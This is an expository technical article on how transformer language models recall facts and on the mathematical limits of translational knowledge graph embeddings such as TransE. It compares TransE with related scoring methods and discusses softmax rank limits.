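# Relation vectors in language models and the limits of translational knowledge embeddings

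## Facts as triples and how a language model recalls them

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Given the prompt "The capital of Poland is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Warsaw". The prompt combines a subject, Poland, with a relation, "capital of". Changing only the subject gives prompts like "The capital of China is", and changing only the relation gives prompts like "The currency of Poland is". This raises the question of whether the model's computation also has one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the relation.

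The simplest division of this kind is addition. The model would hold a vector (a list of numbers) for Poland, add a relation vector that stands for "capital of" and is the same for every country, and get a vector equal or close to the one for Warsaw. This idea is called translation, in the geometric sense of shifting every point by the same amount. A more general version makes the relation an affine map, which multiplies the subject vector by a matrix before adding a constant vector. Possibly neither fits, and the subject and relation interact in a more complex way. Which of these is right matters to anyone who wants to correct or delete a single fact in a model, since a change to Poland's capital should not affect Poland's currency or China's capital.

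### Triples and kinds of relation

Computer scientists write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Poland, capital, Warsaw). The format long predates neural language models. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) cites uses of it from 1956 onwards. A large collection of triples is called a knowledge graph.

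A relation's structure determines which formulas can represent it. Cardinality is how many objects go with a subject and how many subjects go with an object. The other properties in the table describe what one triple implies about another.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Each subject has one object and each object has one subject | "has the capital" |
| One-to-many | A subject can have several objects, but each object has one subject | "is the biological mother of" |
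| Many-to-one | Several subjects can share an object, but each subject has one object | "was born in the country" |
| Many-to-many | Several on both sides | "speaks the language" |
| Symmetric | Holds from B to A whenever it holds from A to B | "is married to" |
| Inverse | A second relation states the same facts from the other end | "child of" for "parent of" |
| Composed | One relation followed by another gives a third | "was born in the city", then "lies in the country", gives "was born in the country" |

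Real relations fit these classes only roughly (South Africa has three capitals), and a relation can have several of the properties at once. For example, "is a sibling of" is both symmetric and many-to-many. The inverse of a one-to-many relation is many-to-one, so the same facts can be easy to represent in one direction and hard in the other.

### What a transformer computes

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state, and each layer updates it by addition:

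h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l. Attention produces a(i, l) using only token i and the tokens before it, and is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. A feed-forward network that works on one position at a time produces m(i, l).

The model predicts the next token from the last position, which in the Polish example is the token "is". Every token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector. After a rescaling step, the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state gives the token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

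Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, so any transformer that gets from "Poland" to "Warsaw" does so by adding vectors. The stronger claim is that the added vector is the same for Poland, China and Peru. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because attention and feed-forward outputs are non-linear functions of the running sum and can differ for every subject.

Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can also apply the output layer early to see which token would rank first if the model stopped there, a technique called the logit lens. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 Medium in which the top token was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" at the end of layer 19. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a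 known weakness of the logit lens, which is that intermediate states may not yet have the format the output layer expects. A variant called the tuned lens learns a separate affine correction for each layer. However, it is trained to match the model's final output, so it can show the final answer at a layer where the model is still at an intermediate step.

### The three-step account of recall

The standard account of how a transformer recalls a fact comes from two early papers on models that are small by present standards. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied which hidden states matter most to a factual prediction in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They ran the model three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. In the clean run, they gave the model an ordinary prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and stored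 every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the last run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the clean run.

Restoring a state just before the prediction helped, as expected. Surprisingly, so did restoring a state at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. At layer 15, restoring that single state recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward outputs accounted for most of the effect, with a peak of 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention.

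In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) then traced the information from that site to the answer. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each with about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly. Their account has three steps.

In the first step, subject enrichment, early and middle layers write many attributes of the subject into the hidden state of its last token. Geva and colleagues read this state through the output layer and compared the top 50 tokens with words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens matched. The tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". When they cancelled the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2, the share of matches fell by about 88%, while cancelling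 attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

Next, the relation reaches the last position. The evidence is that blocking attention from the last position to the non-subject tokens over a window of layers reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. The critical layers for these tokens came before those for the subject.

Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the one attribute that the relation calls for. Blocking the last position from the subject tokens in these layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention output at the last position already had the answer as its top token. In the subject's own hidden state the same answer stood at an average rank of about 1,000, so attention does more than copy the state across. (Some of the blocking effect is an artefact: these models depend heavily on whatever token comes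 first, and with attention to that token left intact the 60% became 40%.)

This result only partly supports a split into subject and relation. Enrichment looks like a subject part, since it adds both Marvel and armor to the state regardless of the question. But the relation works more by selecting than by adding. A fixed vector or an affine map could still approximate this selection well if it acts in the same way on every subject. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues also found an attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention layer) whose weights linked a subject token directly to the answer. Some knowledge about particular subjects therefore seems to be stored in the components that do the extracting, which makes the split less clean.

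Word order also affects whether the hidden state at the subject can depend on the relation. In "The capital of Poland is", the relation comes before "Poland", so the "subject vector" may already contain some of it. This is impossible in "Poland's capital is", where the relation comes later. When Geva and colleagues analyzed the two orders separately, subject information reached the last position in the same range of layers in both. Blocking the relation tokens harmed predictions more, and over a wider range of layers, when those tokens came first, which they attributed to the first-token effect.

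Work on newer models supports the same broad account but revises some details. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward networks in GPT-style models but finds that attention matters more in models based on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family. According to the literature review in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), several mechanisms contribute additively to recall, and researchers have isolated relation information at the final token and transplanted it into other prompts. The transplant result is probably the most encouraging one for the idea that the relation is a separable part. For facts that change over time, the answer depends on the date as well as the subject and relation. In four open-weight models, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*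 (2026) finds that the year in the prompt affects the answer by two parallel routes, one through the subject's hidden state and one directly to the last position.

The subject's representation has turned out to be less compact than the early papers suggested. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each. They froze the subject's hidden state at successive layers, starting from the input vectors, to find the first point after which it needed no more processing. That point came early, at an average of layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. They then gave the later layers this finished state and filled the earlier layers with states from a different subject. LLaMA missed the answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. The wrong subject's states could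 have caused some of these failures, but inserting the correct subject's finished state at every layer still failed in 37.0% and 62.7% of cases. This input is also unnatural, since early layers don't normally receive a finished state. I don't think this rules out a subject vector altogether, but for many facts one hidden state is not enough to stand in for the subject.

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

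Claims about hidden states rest on two kinds of test. The researcher can read the state or change it.

The usual tool for reading hidden states is a probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal representations. For example, a probe might predict the continent from the hidden state at "Poland". If it does well on countries outside its training set, the hidden states contain information about continents, but the model may not use this information when it answers a question.

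One reason is that a flexible probe can learn the task itself by memorising its training examples. Belinkov therefore recommends comparison with control tasks, where the labels are random and only memorisation can succeed. But even a probe that doesn't memorise can find information that the network doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for the same architecture trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses.

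The alternative is to intervene by changing the hidden state and observing the effect on the output. Meng and colleagues did this when they restored states, and Geva and colleagues when they blocked attention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) combined probing with intervention on BERT, an earlier language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained linear probes for a grammatical property, deleted the directions that the probes relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing. A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, yet deleting that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting the part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from losing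 part-of-speech information in particular.

Interventions can mislead too. A deletion may remove more than its target, or push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. If the deletion doesn't change the answer, the model may have another way to produce it, as Barez and colleagues point out. In about 80% of factual recall cases, Hochman and colleagues found a second set of layers that could also produce the answer, but they could not tell whether the model uses those layers in an ordinary run.

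A relation vector therefore has to pass two tests. The first is to read the vectors and check whether Poland's vector plus a fixed vector lies near Warsaw's. The second is to intervene by adding the fixed vector inside a running model and check whether the model outputs "Beijing" for China. Passing the second test is much better evidence that the model can compute with the fixed vector.

### Where the vector idea came from

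The idea that a network could learn relations as operations on vectors is much older than transformers. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small network to answer questions about family relationships, such as who Colin's mother is. Its hidden units came to encode nationality, generation and branch of the family, though nobody had supplied these features. Some of them behave almost arithmetically. For anyone in the third generation, a relation that goes up one generation, such as "mother", gives an answer in the second.

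In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) made the operation explicit by representing each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying a concept's vector by a relation's matrix should give approximately the vector of the related concept. Their first formulation could not properly handle questions with several correct answers, a problem they addressed in *Extracting Distributed Representations of Concepts and Relations from Positive and Negative Propositions*.

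The idea of representing a relation by adding a vector became popular with word2vec, a 2013 method from Tomas Mikolov and colleagues that learns one fixed vector for each word from the words that occur around it. In its best-known example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lies close to "queen", so the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the step from "woman" to "queen". If the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" is likewise roughly the step from "China" to "Beijing", that shared step is a relation vector. Merullo and colleagues note that fixed word vectors typically fail to capture relations in which several subjects share an object. TransE, a method for knowledge graphs also from 2013, nevertheless trains its vectors to fit one shared step for every relation.

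## What translation can and cannot represent

Bordes, Usunier and colleagues proposed TransE in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013) to predict missing facts in a knowledge graph. Each entity has a single vector, whether it is the subject or the object of a triple. Because TransE uses the same translation for every triple with a given relation, it is fairly easy to prove what it can't do.

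### How TransE learns its vectors

Write s, r and o for the vectors of a triple's subject, relation and object. TransE scores the triple by a distance:

d(s + r, o) = ‖s + r − o‖

A small distance means the triple is probably true. The distance can be Euclidean or L1 (the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates). To complete (Poland, capital, ?), the program adds the vectors for "Poland" and "capital" and ranks all entities by their distance from the sum.

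Training on true triples alone would fail, because placing every entity at the same point and setting every relation vector to zero would fit them perfectly. Bordes and colleagues therefore pair each true triple with a corrupted one, in which a random entity replaces either the subject or the object. The loss for the pair is

max(0, γ + d(s + r, o) − d(s′ + r, o′))

where s′ and o′ belong to the corrupted triple and γ is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once the corrupted triple's distance exceeds the true one's by at least γ. It never requires the true distance itself to be zero, which becomes important below. Before each batch of updates, the program rescales all entity vectors to length 1. Otherwise training could widen the gap just by making the vectors longer. Relation vectors can have any length.

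Bordes and colleagues were motivated mainly by hierarchies. In a family tree drawn on paper, the step from parent to child is always one level down. The arithmetic of word2vec was a secondary motivation.

The main test of TransE used FB15k, a part of the Freebase knowledge graph with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. For each test triple, the model ranked candidates for a missing subject or object. Hits@10 is how often the correct entity ranked in the top ten, leaving out other answers already known to be true. TransE scored 47.1%, more than any of the six alternatives. A version with all relation vectors fixed at zero scored 6.3%, so much of TransE's performance depends on those vectors.

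TransE's results varied greatly with the cardinality of the relation, where a side counted as "many" if it had 1.5 or more entities on average. For one-to-many relations, TransE found the subject 65.7% of the time but the object only 19.7%. For many-to-one relations, it found the subject 18.2% of the time and the object 66.7%. It found both the subject and the object 43.7% of the time for one-to-one relations, and for many-to-many relations it found the subject 47.2% of the time and the object 50.0%.

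Other methods in the same comparison did just as badly on the "many" side, so translation may not be the cause of the poor results there. One that multiplies entity and relation vectors scored 13.1% on the objects of one-to-many relations. In *RotatE*, Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) retrained TransE with a different loss and harder corrupted triples, which raised its score from 19.7% to 67.1%. FB15k is also an easy dataset in one respect, because about 81% of its test triples follow from another triple that directly links the same two entities, according to a finding that Sun and colleagues cite.

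### What an exact fit forces

The limits of translation are easiest to see if we assume that training succeeds completely, so that s + r = o for every true triple. Wang, Zhang and colleagues listed the consequences in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes* (2014), and small numbers can illustrate them.

If France is at (1, 0) and the vector for the one-to-many relation "contains the city" is (−1, 1), their sum is (0, 1). Paris, Lyon and every other French city must therefore be at (0, 1).

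In a many-to-one relation, subjects that share an object must likewise have the same vector. If Japan is at (−1, 0) and "lies in the country" is (−1, −1), then Kyoto and Osaka must both be at (0, 1), the result of subtracting the relation vector from Japan.

For a symmetric relation, take the marriage of Marie and Pierre Curie. The two triples require

Marie + r = Pierre and Pierre + r = Marie

Adding the equations gives 2r = 0, so the relation vector is zero and Marie and Pierre have the same vector. If Marie were at (1, 0) and Pierre at (0, 1), one triple would need r = (−1, 1) and the other r = (1, −1).

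The error spreads to other relations because an entity has the same vector in all its triples. Paris lies on the Seine and Lyon on the Rhône, but if the two cities share a vector, adding the vector for "lies on the river" to either one gives the same point, so both get the same river. If both facts fit exactly, the Seine and the Rhône also share a vector, and then so do the English Channel and the Mediterranean, into which they flow.

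Many-to-many relations can also create false facts. In an exact fit, German, French and Italian share a point because all three are official languages of Switzerland. German is also the official language of Austria, so the fit makes French and Italian official languages of Austria as well.

Translation is much better at inverse and composed relations. If r takes a country to its capital, −r takes the capital back to the country. If r₁ takes a person to their city of birth and r₂ takes a city to its country, r₁ + r₂ takes the person to their country of birth, so the composed relation doesn't need a separately trained vector. But addition gives the same result in either order, which is wrong for some relations. For example, a person's father's mother and mother's father would have to be the same point.

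### When the fit is only approximate

Real training leaves errors, so the useful question is how close together the entities must be. Suppose that every true triple has ‖s + r − o‖ ≤ e. If o₁ and o₂ are two objects of the same subject, the triangle inequality gives

‖o₁ − o₂‖ ≤ ‖o₁ − (s + r)‖ + ‖(s + r) − o₂‖ ≤ 2e

The same argument puts two subjects of one object within 2e of each other.

For a symmetric relation between a and b, let u = a + r − b be the error in one direction and w = b + r − a the error in the other. Adding them gives u + w = 2r, and subtracting them gives u − w = 2(a − b). If u and w each have length at most e, then r also has length at most e, and a and b are within e of each other.

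These bounds allow the entities to be distinct, but they limit how much the entities' scores can differ under other relations. Replacing Paris with Lyon in a triple changes its distance by at most ‖Paris − Lyon‖, which is at most 2e. For the false triple (Lyon, river, Seine) to score worse than (Paris, river, Seine) by the margin γ, 2e must be at least γ. With γ = 1, the value that Bordes and colleagues used on FB15k, some true triples must have an error of at least 0.5. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the embeddings away from the exact fit.

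A ball of radius e around s + r also has more room for well-separated objects in high dimensions than in two. In k dimensions, it can hold 2k objects at distance e from the centre, one in each direction along each axis, with at least 1.4e between any two. The vectors for a country's hundred cities therefore needn't be nearly identical, provided that e is large enough.

### How much depends on the loss

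Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function On Then Performance* that earlier proofs about TransE's limits are inaccurate because they assume zero error, while the training loss determines which errors are acceptable. A loss could require every true triple to have the same positive error γ₁, or an error of at most γ₁, and every false triple to have an error above some larger value. The original margin loss sets no common limit, so the acceptable error can differ from triple to triple.

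Once the error can be positive, a symmetric relation no longer forces r to be zero. Let a − b = (0, 0.4) and r = (0.3, 0). The errors in the two directions are (0.3, 0.4) and (0.3, −0.4), both of length 0.5, so a limit of 0.5 accepts both triples. Nayyeri and colleagues show that this works whenever r is at right angles to a − b and

‖r‖² + ‖a − b‖² = γ₁²

TransE's results on FB15k support the claim that the loss function matters. The model reached 87.2% Hits@10 with larger vectors and a fixed upper limit on the error of true triples, compared with 47.1% originally.

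But this reply is only partly successful. In the example, r adds the same sideways displacement in both directions rather than moving a towards b, and b is a good answer for a only because the two are close. The 2e bound for one-to-many relations comes from the triangle inequality and holds for any loss. Nayyeri and colleagues suggest that an upper limit on errors could ease the one-to-many problem too, but they leave this to future work.

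Triples that link an entity to itself cause another problem. For any entity a, the distance from a + r to a is ‖r‖. For a symmetric pair, r is the average of the two errors u and w, so ‖r‖ can't exceed the larger of their lengths. So whatever the loss, the model ranks a person as their own spouse at least as highly as the real spouse in at least one of the two directions. Nayyeri and colleagues themselves prove a related limit, that TransE can't represent a relation that only some entities have to themselves. In an election, for example, some candidates vote for themselves and others don't, but TransE gives every self-vote the same score, ‖r‖, so it must accept all or none.

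Yao and Xu (2019), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding Bi-Vector Models for Symmetric Relation*, found this failure in trained models. They took FB15k and WN18, a dataset of relations between word senses, and added the reverse of each symmetric triple where it was missing. They then trained TransE and two of its extensions, and tested them on 10,000 triples that linked a random entity to itself by a symmetric relation. All three models always ranked the entity itself first. It would be easy in practice to bar an entity from being its own answer, but Yao and Xu instead gave each symmetric relation two vectors and used whichever fitted better. On the extended FB15k, this raised TransE's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer) from 0.490 to 0.534.

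Self-links may also explain an odd result for WN18. In figures quoted by Sun and colleagues, TransE ranked the right answer in the top three 88.8% of the time but first only 11.3% of the time. We would expect this if the subject itself usually came first, though Sun and colleagues don't test that explanation. A better loss doesn't seem to fix the problem. On WN18RR, a harder version of WN18 with many symmetric triples, Nayyeri and colleagues' improved TransE had a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.200, while their extension of TransE to complex numbers reached 0.389 with the same loss.

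There is a further limit that has nothing to do with small errors. Suppose that Ann's first language is French and her second is German, and that for Ben it's the other way round. Every person has one answer to each question, so cardinality causes no trouble. Yet TransE with Euclidean distance can't rank the right language first in all four cases. For any point x, define

F(x) = ‖x − German‖² − ‖x − French‖²

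which is positive when x is nearer to French. The terms in ‖x‖² cancel, so F is a linear function of x plus a constant. The points Ann + first and Ben + second have the same sum as Ann + second and Ben + first, and therefore

F(Ann + first) + F(Ben + second) = F(Ann + second) + F(Ben + first)

The right answers require both terms on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative, which is impossible. More dimensions or a wider margin wouldn't help, although the proof doesn't cover the L1 distance. Bordes and colleagues recognised the underlying weakness. When they expanded the squared distance, they got only products of two vectors, none combining subject, relation and object. They reported that TransE did poorly on a small kinship dataset, where three-way interactions are crucial.

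### Points and pairs

The table compares TransE with five of the many other formulas researchers have proposed. A lower score is better for the first three methods in the table, and a higher score is better for the rest.

| Method | Score | One-to-many and many-to-one | Symmetric relation | Inverse relation | Composed relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | ‖s + r − o‖ | Entities collapse | Only with r = 0 | −r | r₁ + r₂ |
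| TransH | ‖s⊥ + r − o⊥‖² | Yes | With r = 0, but entities can differ | −r on the same hyperplane | Only in special cases |
| RotatE | ‖s ∘ r − o‖ | Entities collapse | Angles of 0° or 180° | Opposite angles | Angles add |
| RESCAL | sᵀMo | Yes | M equal to its transpose | Transpose of M | No guarantee |
| DistMult | Σ sᵢrᵢoᵢ | Yes | Always symmetric | No | No guarantee |
| ComplEx | Re(Σ sᵢrᵢōᵢ) | Yes | r real | Conjugate of r | No guarantee |

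TransH is the proposal of Wang and colleagues. It gives each relation a direction n of length 1 as well as a vector r, and ignores differences along n. In formula, s⊥ = s − (n·s)n, and likewise for o. If n is (0, 1), Paris at (0.6, 0.8) and Lyon at (0.6, −0.8) both become (0.6, 0). The relation "contains the city" can treat them as the same while another relation, with a different n, tells them apart. (Sun and colleagues class TransH among the methods that can't infer inverses, but reversing r on the same hyperplane gives each reversed triple exactly the original score.)

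On FB15k, TransH raised Hits@10 for the objects of one-to-many relations from 19.7% to 39.8%. For "has the spouse", Hits@10 rose from 18.5% to 35.2% when predicting the subject and to 42.6% when predicting the object. But one-to-one relations, which don't need the hyperplane, improved by about as much, from 43.7% to 65.5% for objects, so a good part of the gain must have another cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that better vectors for some entities improve the rest of the graph.

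RotatE, from Sun and colleagues, replaces addition with rotation. Its vectors consist of complex numbers, and each coordinate of r has length 1, so multiplying by it rotates the corresponding coordinate of s through a fixed angle. A half-turn takes Marie at 1 to Pierre at −1, and a second half-turn takes Pierre back to Marie. Two vectors can therefore be far apart and still have a symmetric relation. In a model trained on WN18, the angles for "similar to" were all close to 0° or 180°, as expected for a symmetric relation.

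Rotation doesn't help with one-to-many relations, however, because it still sends France to only one point. Any rule that computes one point f(s) from the subject and then looks for objects near it has the same limitation. Two objects within e of f(s) are within 2e of each other, whether f is a translation, an affine map or a large neural network. For many-to-one relations, the type of map matters. Translations and rotations are reversible, so they can't send two distinct subjects to the same point, but an affine map can, because its matrix can flatten the space. For example, a matrix that deletes the second coordinate sends (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) to the same point.

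RESCAL, DistMult and ComplEx avoid the problem by scoring each subject–object pair instead of setting a target point for the object. RESCAL uses a bilinear form with a full matrix M for each relation. With France at (1, 0) and M equal to the identity matrix, Paris and Lyon at the positions above both score 0.6, while Berlin at (−1, 0) scores −1. The two French cities are 1.6 apart, and the model doesn't require them to be closer. Adding a relation vector to the subject can also allow this if the score is a dot product. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Flexible Translation*, required only that s + r and o point in the same direction, so that several objects of one subject could differ in length. Language models also score words by dot product.

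On FB15k, RESCAL needed 87.8 million parameters, compared with 0.81 million for TransE, and its Hits@10 was 44.1%, slightly lower than TransE's. DistMult uses fewer parameters because it keeps only the diagonal of M. Swapping s and o then leaves the score unchanged, so the model can't distinguish "parent of" from "child of". This hardly matters on FB15k. As Sun and colleagues point out, (USA, nationality, Obama) gets the same score as the true triple, but a country is never a sensible subject for "nationality".

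ComplEx restores direction by using complex numbers and taking the conjugate of the object's vector, written ō. The real part of the relation vector r adds a term to the score that stays the same when subject and object swap places, the imaginary part adds one that changes sign, and a relation can mix the two in any proportion.

Pair scores have their own weakness with composition, because two likely steps don't guarantee a likely composed fact. Take three entities at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and let M be the identity matrix for two relations. The first entity scores 0.7 with the second, and the second scores 0.7 with the third, but the first scores 0 with the third. The model can still store the composed fact if training includes it.

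Sun and colleagues trained TransE, RotatE and ComplEx under the same conditions, so their Hits@10 results on FB15k are a fairer test of the cardinality argument than the 2013 results.

| Method | One-to-many: finding the object | Many-to-one: finding the subject | One-to-many: finding the subject | Many-to-one: finding the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 67.1% | 56.7% | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| RotatE | 71.3% | 60.2% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
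| ComplEx | 82.3% | 69.2% | 96.9% | 95.2% |

TransE, RotatE and ComplEx perform nearly equally well when there is a single right answer. When there are several, ComplEx scores 9 to 15 points higher than the other two, and RotatE is only slightly better than TransE. This fits the theory well, although TransE still reaches 67.1% by packing objects into a small region.

A model that scores pairs is still limited by the number of dimensions in its vectors. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) gives a lower bound on the number required to reproduce a graph's exact rankings. The bound is one less than the sign rank of a table that has +1 for each true triple and −1 for each false one. The sign rank is the smallest rank of any matrix whose entries have the same signs as the table's. The paper also expresses earlier guarantees for RESCAL and ComplEx in terms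 of sign rank.

This bound depends less on the number of entities than on the pattern of facts. For example, a one-to-one relation between a thousand countries and their capitals has a sign rank of at most 3. If each country and its capital share their own angle on a circle, subtracting a suitable constant from all the dot products leaves only the matching pairs positive. Irregular many-to-many relations can have a much higher sign rank.

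### Which relations suit an offset

These proofs concern what a formula could represent and don't describe the vectors learned from text. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019) tried to connect the two in *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*. They started from the fact that word2vec's vectors approximately encode how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. A relation between two words should then appear as a relation between the sets of words they tend to occur with.

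In some word pairs, one word occurs with roughly the same words as the other, plus a fixed set of additional words. For example, "king" occurs with roughly the words that "man" does, plus those that go with "royal". Allen and colleagues call this difference a context shift. If all pairs in a relation have the same shift, their vectors differ by the same offset, and translation is the right model for this one-to-one case. If the shift can be any of a set, such as any city, the relation can have several objects and the offset varies.

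Other pairs, such as "milk" and "cheese", share only some of the words they appear with. Detecting this overlap requires a matrix that keeps the relevant part of both vectors and discards the rest, which an offset can't do. Allen and colleagues therefore predict that mere relatedness needs a matrix and almost no offset, while hierarchical and part–whole relations need both.

They tested the prediction on WN18RR with TransE, DistMult and two versions of the MuRE model. The full version multiplies the subject's vector by a diagonal matrix and adds an offset, while the restricted version only adds the offset. Both versions also give each entity a bias, a number that raises or lowers all its scores. The table gives Hits@10 for three of the relations and for the whole dataset.

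| Relation | TransE | MuRE, offset only | DistMult, matrix only | MuRE, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivationally related form (relatedness) | 93% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Has part (context shift) | 4% | 31% | 28% | 35% |
| Hypernym, or "is a kind of" (hierarchy) | 2% | 20% | 19% | 28% |
| All relations | 38% | 52% | 51% | 57% |

The combined model did best overall, as predicted. The offset-only version matched DistMult when given biases and the same training as the other models, so TransE's low scores for "has part" and "hypernym" must come largely from something other than translation. The case against a pure offset is therefore weaker than TransE's results suggest.

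TransE did well on derivationally related forms, even though they are almost always symmetric, because a relation vector near zero places related words close together. Hits@10 still counts an answer as right if the subject itself ranks first. The learned vectors fit this explanation. In the offset-only MuRE, the relation vectors for the three relatedness relations had lengths between 0.45 and 0.97, compared with 1.5 to 3.2 for all the others.

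In a stricter test, Allen and colleagues had the models classify each triple as true or false. The offset-only version accepted 24% of the unseen true triples for "has part", compared with 22% for the combined model and 5% for DistMult. But it also accepted many false triples. Allen and colleagues checked a sample of accepted triples that weren't in the dataset, and judged about 31% correct for the offset-only version and 73% for the combined model. The offset seems to locate the region of the embedding space where the answer lies, while the matrix helps to exclude wrong entities in that region.

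## Which limits carry over to a model that predicts words

The proofs about TransE depend on its scoring answers by distance and using the same vector for an entity as subject and as object. A language model scores words by dot product, and it represents an entity by a hidden state when the entity is in the prompt and by an unembedding vector when it is a possible answer. Some of the proofs therefore fail for a language model, even if it does recall facts by addition. But the problem of the two people with opposite first and second languages remains, and elementary algebra shows that it is worse for a language model than for TransE.

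### Several answers to one question

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, with unembedding vectors Paris (1, 0), Lyon (0, 1) and Tokyo (−1, −1). After the prompt "A city in France is", its final hidden state is (3, 3). The logits are

Paris: 3·1 + 3·0 = 3  
Lyon: 3·0 + 3·1 = 3  
Tokyo: 3·(−1) + 3·(−1) = −6

Softmax turns these into just under 50% each for Paris and Lyon and about 0.006% for Tokyo. Both French cities are good answers, yet their vectors are at right angles. For a final state h, the two score equally whenever

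h · (Paris − Lyon) = 0

This equation restricts the direction of the difference between the two vectors, but not its length. The probabilities can also differ. If Paris follows the prompt twice as often as Lyon in the training text, a final state of (3.35, 2.65) gives almost exactly that ratio.

The triangle inequality still holds here, but it no longer matters. The state (3, 3) is 3.6 away from both Paris and Lyon, so the inequality only requires them to be within 7.2 of each other. Training doesn't push these distances towards zero, because the loss depends only on differences between logits. Doubling the state to (6, 6) moves it further from Paris and Lyon and lowers the probability the model gives Tokyo even further.

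Many-to-one relations work the same way. The states (−1, −4) and (−4, −1) both give Tokyo a logit of 5 and the other cities at most −1, so two subjects with the same answer can have quite different states.

### The rank limit of the output layer

Scoring words by dot product also prevents some pairs of words from being the two best answers. For example, if four cities have unembedding vectors at the corners of a square, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), no final state can score two opposite corners above the other two. For a state (x, y), one pair of opposite corners scores x and −x, and the other scores y and −y. Each pair has one score that is zero or more and one that is zero or less, so both scores in one pair can't beat both scores in the other.

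Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) stated the general version in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. If the final states for all possible contexts are the rows of a matrix H, and the unembedding vectors are the rows of a matrix W, then the logits are HWᵀ, whose rank is at most d, the length of a hidden state. The true log-probabilities for every context and every word form another matrix, A. Adding a constant to a whole row of logits doesn't change the softmax output, and doing this to any number of rows changes the rank by at most one. So if d is less than the rank of A minus one, the model must get the probabilities wrong in some context, however powerful its earlier layers are. Yang and colleagues conjectured that for natural language the rank of A far exceeds the few hundred dimensions then usual, but they couldn't prove it.

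The limit is mild for factual recall. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely next word its correct probability to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. When a question has several correct answers, *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that 2k dimensions are enough to spread the probability evenly over any k words. The unembedding vectors are arranged as the corners of a solid in which any k corners share a face. A final state at right angles to that face gives those k words equal scores and every other word a lower one, and lengthening the state drives the other words' probabilities towards zero. In the three-city example, the face is the edge from Paris to Lyon. With hidden states of 4,096 dimensions, a common size, k can be as high as 2,048. Yang and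 colleagues' condition is stricter because it also requires the model to match the small probabilities of all the wrong words.

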